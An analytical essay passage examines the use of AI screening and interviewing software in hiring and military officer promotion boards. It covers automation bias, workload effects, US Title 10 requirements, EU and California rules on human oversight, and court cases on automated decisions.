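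The difficulty of checking an output also matters. In *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2017), David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed experiments from medicine and other fields and found that people could rely too much on a system even when they had only one task. They suggested that this is partly because the system's advice takes effort to verify. A board member can check in seconds whether a soldier has completed a course, but checking a merit score of 7.4 requires reading the file, which is the work the score was supposed to save.

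An overloaded promotion board has the most to gain from screening software, but its members are also the least able to check it. The outputs that seem to save the most reading are the ones members are most likely to accept without opening the officers' files.

### When AI conducted the interviews

The largest field experiment on these questions comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a company that recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took language and analytical tests, and a human recruiter reviewed the results and made the decision in every case. People therefore judged the information the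 AI gathered, much as supporters of decision support recommend.

The table compares applicants whom the researchers assigned directly to a person or to the AI. The times cover only people who applied online and started work.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| Median days from application to interview | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Median days from interview to offer | 2.58 | 6.69 |
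| Median days from application to first day at work | 19 | 22 |

The AI improved the results, although the company's own recruiters had expected it to do worse. Applicants it interviewed were 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later, and its interviews drew out more of the information recruiters used. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a later version of the study, also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

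However, hiring took slightly longer overall, although the difference was only marginally significant. Interviews happened sooner because the AI was available at any hour, but recruiters took about four days longer to reach a decision. Jabarian and Henkel had expected that recruiters might need more time for applicants they hadn't interviewed themselves, and they describe the result as a queue that moved from scheduling to evaluation. For example, if a team can review 100 interviews a day and the AI conducts 120, 200 are waiting after ten days, and each new one waits two days.

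These figures measure elapsed days, not hours of work. An interview might wait six days for a review that takes ten minutes. Recruiters no longer had to hold the interviews, so they may have saved a lot of labour even though applicants waited longer.

Jabarian and Henkel's cost estimates are also an incomplete measure of work. For a low-wage country, they estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 and an AI interview $1.30, plus a one-off $10,000 to set up the AI. Each AI interview saves $1.18, so the firm breaks even after about 8,500 interviews. At their highest AI price, $3.03, it never breaks even. In a high-wage country, where a human interview costs $6.37, the firm breaks even after about 2,000 interviews at the lowest AI price.

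The calculation does not separately count the extra time a recruiter spends reviewing an interview they did not conduct. The median AI interview lasted 9.6 minutes. If human interviews last about as long, a minute of a recruiter's time costs roughly 26 cents, and less than five minutes of extra review would use up the $1.18. Some interviews also need a person to step in. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases.

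Recruiters gave higher scores to the AI's interviews than to their own, but when deciding, they put less weight on those scores and more on the language test. That was a reasonable response to evidence they hadn't gathered themselves, but it depended on having a separate test that was quick to read, and a promotion board has nothing similar.

An employer could remove the new queue by letting software assess the interviews too. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that employers now widely use AI to assess recorded answers. This saves recruiters time because software replaces some of their judgement, as in the 3,000-file example.

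Work can also move to the applicants. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers advertised four jobs, received 4,323 applications and invited every applicant to an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. The 1,108 people who completed it spent about 650 hours in total, though most of them could not get one of the four jobs. Recruiters who received the AI's reports had more to read about each person, since they also had the résumé and a résumé score.

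*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cautions that the interview experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. The experiment's results apply even less directly to promotion boards, which usually do not interview candidates. The queue problem seems more general, because it can arise wherever software produces material faster than people can judge it.

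### When saved time becomes a higher quota

A manager who sees that reviewers have time to spare may give them more cases. Suppose the same five members now receive 5,000 files instead of 3,000. Software removes 2,000 of them, and reading the other 3,000 takes 500 hours, as before. One-minute checks on the excluded files add 33 hours. The service has handled 2,000 more files, which may be very valuable, but the members have no more time for hard cases than they had without the software.

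Armed forces are more likely to use automation to reduce a board's time or size than to review more files, because rank and seniority largely determine how many people come up for promotion. Saling's plan, for example, was for generals to spend three days checking results instead of three weeks reading. A service could also reduce a board from five members to three, which would cut the total reading time for 1,800 files from 300 hours to 180. But with fewer scores per file, chance would affect the results more. If members' scores correlate at 0.60, the expected correlation between two separate boards falls from 0.88 to 0.82.

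The Army's command assessment shows how much time the harder judgements can take. Spain, who advised the task force behind it and moderated one of its panels, reports that the first full round, in early 2020, used 24 panels of five voting members. Each panel sat for a week, so the round took 120 weeks of senior officers' time. The panels included 72 generals, more than a fifth of the Army's one- and two-star generals, and the round cost $2.5 million in travel, supplies and similar expenses. Of the 436 officers chosen, 150 would not have won a command on their files alone. The extra work changed the decisions, though this doesn't prove that those 150 were better commanders.

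A file board of 25 members sitting for three weeks would take a combined 75 weeks of their time, so replacing it with software would have freed less than two-thirds of the time the panels needed. The Army had also decided years before AutoCSL's first live run to spend the time on assessments, and it cancelled the assessments in 2025. Time saved by software goes to harder judgements only if somebody has planned those judgements and keeps funding them.

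AI can also add to the reading. Applicants who can write a cover letter in seconds may apply for many more jobs, and an employer that uses software to handle the extra applications may end up with as much work as before. Promotion boards have some protection, because officers can't multiply their files and the forms limit what raters write, to 1,056 characters for a Marine reporting senior. But McNeil already describes an "adjective arms race" among raters, and a chatbot could supply the strongest adjectives to all of them. Board members would then need to read more of each file to tell the officers apart. Letters of recommendation have fewer limits, and McNeil says they already add to the load on Marine boards.

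A service that wants board members to spend the saved time on judgement could limit how many files each member reviews a day before it introduces the software. At twenty minutes per file, a member could review 24 in an eight-hour day. McNeil compares board members with pilots, whose rest is protected by Marine Corps rules, and a limit on files would work in much the same way.

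## What the law requires and who answers to the person judged

A daily limit on files would also help board members keep a promise they already make in writing. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, every member of an officer promotion board signs a report certifying that the board "has carefully considered the record of each officer" whose name it received. Boards for reserve officers must provide the same certification.

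### Officer boards under Title 10

These statutes leave little room for software to decide. The U.S. Code's *Composition of selection boards* requires at least five officers, all of higher grade than the candidates, so a program can't be a member. The board may recommend an officer only if a majority of members support the recommendation and find the officer both fully qualified and among the best qualified. All the members must first consider any adverse information. The U.S. Code also bars a service from promoting an active-duty officer without a board's consideration and recommendation, unless another law allows it.

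That last rule blocks an arrangement that works for security clearances, in which software may approve clear cases but never reject anyone. A board has to consider an officer's file, however strong it is. A list that takes effect unless a member objects would not meet the requirements either, because a lack of objections isn't a majority recommendation.

Board members must certify that they considered each officer's record, so screening officers out with software creates a problem. Suppose software removes 300 of the 1,041 officers in the major's category. If the Secretary of the Air Force still sends the board all 1,041 names, the members can't honestly sign the certificate. If the Secretary sends only the remaining 741, the certificate is true, but 300 officers never get the consideration they were due.

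The law is less clear on whether board members may rely on summaries. The certificate refers to "the record", which suggests that reading a one-page digest isn't enough, but the law sets no minimum reading time. The Marine board that had 4.9 minutes per officer had to certify, like any other board, that it had carefully considered the record. A member who spent those minutes on a good summary and the two or three reports it pointed to might well have considered the record more carefully than one who leafed through 180 pages.

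The Secretary must check each board's report and, if it breaches the law or the board's instructions, return it with a written explanation. A board that openly let software do its work could therefore have its whole list sent back.

These requirements apply to boards that recommend officers for promotion, not to enlisted promotions or invitations to compete for command. That probably explains why the Army could use AutoCSL and start its pilot for sergeants without going to Congress first. Malejko told Task & Purpose that the Army needs additional authorities from Congress before it extends the screening to officer boards, which seems right given the certificate.

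### The remedy for a wrong result

An officer who thinks a board made a mistake has to seek a remedy within the service first. The U.S. Code provides two routes to a special selection board.

| | The board never considered the officer | The board considered the officer unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Administrative error | Material error, illegal action or missing information |
| Must the Secretary convene a special board? | Yes | No, the Secretary may |
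| If the special board also says no | It counts as a failure of selection | No additional failure |

An officer whom the special board selects gets the rank, pay and seniority they would have had if the first board had selected them. The special board can also consider people who have left the service or died.

Congress wrote neither route with software in mind. An officer whom a program screened out seems to fit the first column, but a deliberate screening policy isn't obviously an "administrative error". It would be strange if an officer had a right to a new board when a clerk lost the file but not when a program discarded it.

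A summary wrongly stating that the major had lost a command would be a material error of fact. But if the summary only left out the major's best report, the Air Force could point out that the board had the report in the file, even if no member looked at it.

In either case, the major would first have to find out what the summary contained. The law restricts disclosure of a board's recommendations, and another section of Title 10 shields the board's discussions from legal process. The simplest solution would be to send the major the summary beforehand, along with the data printout that officers already have to check, because the major would spot an error in a summary of their own career faster than a specialist would.

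Going to court takes longer. A judge may overturn a refusal to convene a special board, or the board's result, only on narrow grounds, such as that the decision was arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence. If the service doesn't respond to an application, the law treats the silence as a refusal only after six months, and the Secretary can extend that by up to six more. Under "up or out", the major could be a civilian before any judge looked at the case. A judge who finds the refusal unlawful sends the case to a special board rather than awarding the promotion.

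### Computer summaries and the 2027 defence bill

The Pentagon's own rules allow more use of software than the statutes might suggest. Gelder and colleagues report that since 2013 a department instruction has explicitly let promotion boards consider "automated computer summaries" of information in an officer's official record. That wording covers a paragraph written by a language model as well as a table of dates and postings.

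A predicted score fits them less well. PReSS derives its weights from other officers' careers, so its score adds information that isn't in the major's record. Gelder and colleagues describe a fictional promotion board that receives metrics produced by machine learning, but they leave open whether this would be legal. As a working rule, they presume that a personnel decision that would be unlawful without machine learning is also unlawful with it.

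The Army first ran AutoCSL live in 2023. That same year, Gelder and colleagues thought it might be a long time before anyone considered automating many personnel decisions.

The annual defence authorisation act would be the obvious place for Congress to give the Army the authority it says it needs, but the early versions of the 2027 bill didn't do so. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026, has no section on automated screening of officers. In July, the Congressional Research Service highlighted provisions on officer promotion in the House and Senate committee bills. None of them covers automated screening, and most concern senior officials delaying promotions or removing generals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*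 (2026) was still a bill on 8 December, so whether the Army gets this authority depends on the personnel title of whatever Congress finally passes.

Two sections of the House Armed Services Committee text are closely related to this subject. One would let a service keep passed-over officers on active duty without a continuation board, provided the Secretary recommends everyone found fully qualified. Congress seems willing to drop the board when nobody is worse off without it, which is also when approve-only software is safest. The other section would set up an Army pilot that includes "decision-support tools" for readiness and retention decisions, and would require the Army to report what further authorities it needs. The Army could use that report to formally request screening.

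#### Who would check the software

New authority would be more useful if the Pentagon had enough staff to supervise its use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, examined how the department carries out its "Responsible AI" policy. A central office under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer writes the guidance, and the services do most of the work. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts at that point.

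The three staff weren't supposed to inspect all 378 uses themselves, so the ratio of 126 to one exaggerates the problem. But the audit found other signs of strain, and the GAO recommended that the office address its workforce needs and define roles in the forum where the services are meant to settle responsible-AI issues. The Chief Digital and AI Officer had reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but in August 2025 the department moved the position down a level, under the research and engineering chief. The department's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed.

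In practice, the Army or Air Force would mostly supervise its own promotion software. That makes published error limits and outside audits more important, because a service that has told Congress its screening works will be reluctant to find that it wrongly excluded thirty officers.

### What counts as human involvement in civilian law

Title 10 relies on the board members' signatures. Civilian lawmakers, especially in Europe, have had to deal with employers who can easily use a signature to get around the rules.

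Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Dismissal and rejection for a job would normally qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

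An employer could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidance first adopted in 2017. Under the guidance, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, ruling that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave the lender a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's act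 had counted, the applicant would have had rights only against the lender, which, unlike SCHUFA, couldn't explain the score.

For personnel software, the ruling suggests that what happens to people with low scores matters more than who signs the final decision. If a board rejected nearly everyone whom software marked "do not select", the mark could count as the decision, even if the board members signed it. I think this is a sensible starting point, but near-total agreement is as ambiguous as a low override rate, and a court would need something like planted test files to interpret it.

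The EU's AI Act, a separate law passed in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. It classes software for hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk. Developers must build such systems so that a person can understand their limits and override or stop them, and the law specifically mentions automation bias. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell workers that the system is in use. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

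These duties were due to apply to employment systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postponed that date to December 2027 at the latest. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army that built software only to rank its own officers could probably claim the exemption. A commercial hiring product that an army also bought would remain covered in its civilian uses.

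The EU's Platform Work Directive, also of 2024, has the strictest rules on dismissal. It covers people who find work through an app, such as drivers and couriers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, and the company must give written reasons. The worker can ask for a review and must get an answer within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

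The directive also protects the people who oversee the software from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, including for overriding the software. This provision is less famous but may matter more, because a right to override is little use to a reviewer whose manager behaves like the managers in the bonus experiment. Most laws on human oversight ignore this problem.

California's privacy regulations set out the most practical test. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, including promotion and dismissal, must meet its specific requirements by January 2027. The requirements apply when software replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. To show that it hasn't, a business needs a person who

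- knows how to interpret the software's output,
- analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to change the decision.

Suppose a colonel with full power to reverse any result spends an hour approving the software's 300 rejections. That is twelve seconds each. The colonel passes the third part of the test and may pass the first, but nobody can analyse fifteen years of reports in twelve seconds. (The regulations cover larger businesses, not armed forces, so the colonel is safe from them.)

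A second set of California rules, issued by the state's Civil Rights Council, took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems but don't require a human decision. They also require employers to keep the related records for four years. The Air Force would have difficulty meeting that requirement because it destroys its boards' score sheets.

### What judges looked for in Amsterdam and Houston

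Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and argued that the company had breached Article 22. Uber replied that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 and found that the staff's part had been little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not convincingly explained what its reviewers did with the evidence, and the reviewers had not heard the drivers' side.

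The two courts differed mainly over how much Uber had to prove. The first was satisfied that a review team existed, while the second wanted to know what the team had done in these cases. An armed service that expects to defend a system in court should therefore keep records of the review itself rather than rely on a flow chart that includes a human reviewer. The records might show which documents a member opened and what the member thought before seeing the score.

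Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a formula that estimated how much they had improved their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. A software company owned the formula and kept it secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled later that year and agreed not to use such scores for dismissals unless teachers could verify them.

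The district also acknowledged that it couldn't simply correct one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis could change everyone else's. An order of merit list has a milder version of this problem, since moving the major up one place moves somebody else down.

The judge in the Houston case rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including the claim that the system was too irrational to be lawful. The ruling was therefore not the victory for human judgement that people often call it, and a published formula that teachers could check for themselves might have survived. By that standard, the Air Force's points system for staff sergeants does well, since each airman can add up the numbers. PReSS might pass if the service disclosed its weights. A large language model that rated files would have much more difficulty, because even its developers can't trace how it reached a particular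 score.

Officers couldn't simply copy the teachers' argument, because it depended on the teachers' legally protected interest in keeping their jobs. American courts have generally held that an officer has no such interest in a promotion. The major's protection comes from Title 10, which Congress can change.

### The claim to a human judge, whatever the error rate

Most of the arguments so far would no longer apply if software became accurate enough, but some people think the major would still be owed a human judge.

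Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, connects human discretion with the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits. A learned model can't quite do this, even when its prediction is right, because it rates a major by what happened to other people with similar files. Experienced colonels do much the same. A colonel who reads "dependable officer" as faint praise is judging the major by what the phrase meant in other people's reports. But a colonel can notice that this particular rater calls everyone dependable, and drop the generalisation.

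Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. This reason for human judgement doesn't depend on skill. They had criminal trials in mind, but the argument also fits promotion boards well. Every colonel on the major's board was once a major waiting for a result, and some will soon be candidates for general, whereas software has no career at stake. The argument supports having people with the right experience on the board, but it would count for little if those people merely signed what the software produced.

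Another objection is that automation could deny officers the right to a hearing. A candidate for promotion doesn't appear before the board, so a letter to the board is the only chance to speak. AutoCSL used nothing that the officer had written. If an officer board adopted a similar screen, the major could be rejected before anyone saw the letter explaining a bad year. I think this is the strongest objection of the group, because better accuracy doesn't answer it. Having software process the letter wouldn't be enough either, if the point of writing is to be heard by someone who can be persuaded.

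Finally, someone should have to answer for the result. The Secretary knows whom to ask when five officers sign a certificate, but if a program rejects the major, responsibility is spread over the people who chose the training data, set the cut line and approved the purchase. Congress could partly address this by requiring a named official to sign for the software, as board members sign for the files, and to certify its tested rate of wrongful exclusion in each branch. The official would then at least have a reason to read the test results. This wouldn't satisfy someone who believes the duty is owed to the major personally.

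#### What boards give an officer now

The trouble with these arguments is that existing boards don't meet their standards very well. An officer who is passed over gets neither a score nor reasons, and can't question the members about the certificate they address to the Secretary.

By law, officers selected for promotion can demand an explanation if the promotion is delayed, but officers who were not selected have no such right. The Congressional Research Service explains that an officer whose promotion is delayed must receive written notice of the grounds, unless giving it is impracticable. The Senate committee's 2027 bill would remove that exception.

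Software could in principle explain more than a board does. PReSS can list the phrases that lowered a score. But the cause of a score isn't always a justification for it. The major may have lost points because their reports lack the words "Joint Staff next", and could reasonably reply that this has nothing to do with how well they would lead a squadron. The European court ruled on explanations of automated decisions in February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract based on an automated credit check. It held that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, and that handing over a complex formula doesn't achieve that.

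Human discretion can also be partial. A board member may favour people from the same branch, and a superior may lean on the board. The U.S. Code forbids officials to censure members over their recommendations or to try to coerce them, which suggests that Congress thought the danger was real. Software can't be intimidated, but an official could pressure the people who maintain it into changing one weight, and so alter hundreds of results without speaking to a board member. The ban on influencing a board by "unauthorized means" might cover this. To make sure it does, a service that uses promotion software should log every change and show the log to the board.

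In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq argues against a general right of this kind and suggests that people may often be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human board would exclude 40 deserving officers and the software only 20. Insisting on the board would then deny 20 more officers a promotion they deserved, and perhaps end their careers. Someone who believes in a human judge "whatever the error rate" has to accept this, and I doubt that many would if the figures were 400 and 20. But few people would give up any hearing at all to save one officer in a thousand from being wrongly excluded.

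A compromise is to let software decide first and give anyone who objects a human review. This is roughly what Article 22 requires when an employer relies on a contract or on consent. It works well where few people object. In the major's category, 556 officers missed promotion, and with a career at stake, most of them would have good reason to request a review. Reading all their files at twenty minutes each would take one reader about 185 hours, over half the time needed to read everyone's. If the places had already gone to others, a successful objector would need an extra place, or someone else would have to lose theirs.

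### How candidates and managers react

People generally say in surveys that they would prefer to be judged by a human. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), a Pew Research Center survey of US adults, found that 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision and only 7% favoured it. Fewer, 41%, opposed letting AI review applications. Yet 47% of respondents expected AI to do better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, while 15% expected it to do worse.

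*When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) found a likely reason for the distrust, which isn't mainly about bias. In four laboratory experiments with 798 people, and another with 1,654 people inside an organisation, participants saw personnel decisions by algorithms as less fair than identical decisions by people. They suspected that the algorithm had reduced a person to numbers and missed qualities or circumstances that mattered. That suspicion would be justified for AutoCSL, which read only part of each evaluation.

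Whether people consider an algorithm fair also depends on the task. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, Min Kyung Lee (2018) asked people about four management decisions. They considered an algorithm as fair as a manager for assigning work and setting schedules, but less fair for hiring and evaluating performance. An armed service should therefore expect less resistance to software that checks course certificates than to software that rates leadership.

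*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) also found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this effect was larger than that of being told the algorithm was strongly biased against some groups. A satisfaction survey of newly promoted lieutenant colonels would therefore reveal very little about the software. The service would have to ask the officers who were passed over, preferably before they left the military.

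People can choose differently from what they tell pollsters. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment in the Philippines, 78% of the applicants who could pick their interviewer picked the AI. They may have liked its convenience or expected less prejudice from it. But they were choosing only their interviewer, and a human recruiter still made the decision. They were also seeking entry-level jobs, where a rejected applicant can apply to another company. An officer facing "up or out" cannot apply to another air force, and none of these studies tested people in that position.

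Managers have their own reasons to resist standardised methods. In *Threat of Technological Unemployment*, Nolan, Carter and Dalal (2016) found that people gave hiring managers less credit for decisions made with such methods. A colonel who expects to get less credit for following software may override it for reasons unrelated to the officer's file.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants who could earn money by accurately predicting students' test scores were much more likely to rely on an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. How much they could adjust them made little difference. For a promotion board, this supports the limited adjustments that Kuncel and colleagues suggested. Members might be more willing to use a software score if they could change it by half a point, with a written reason, than if they could only accept or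 reject it.
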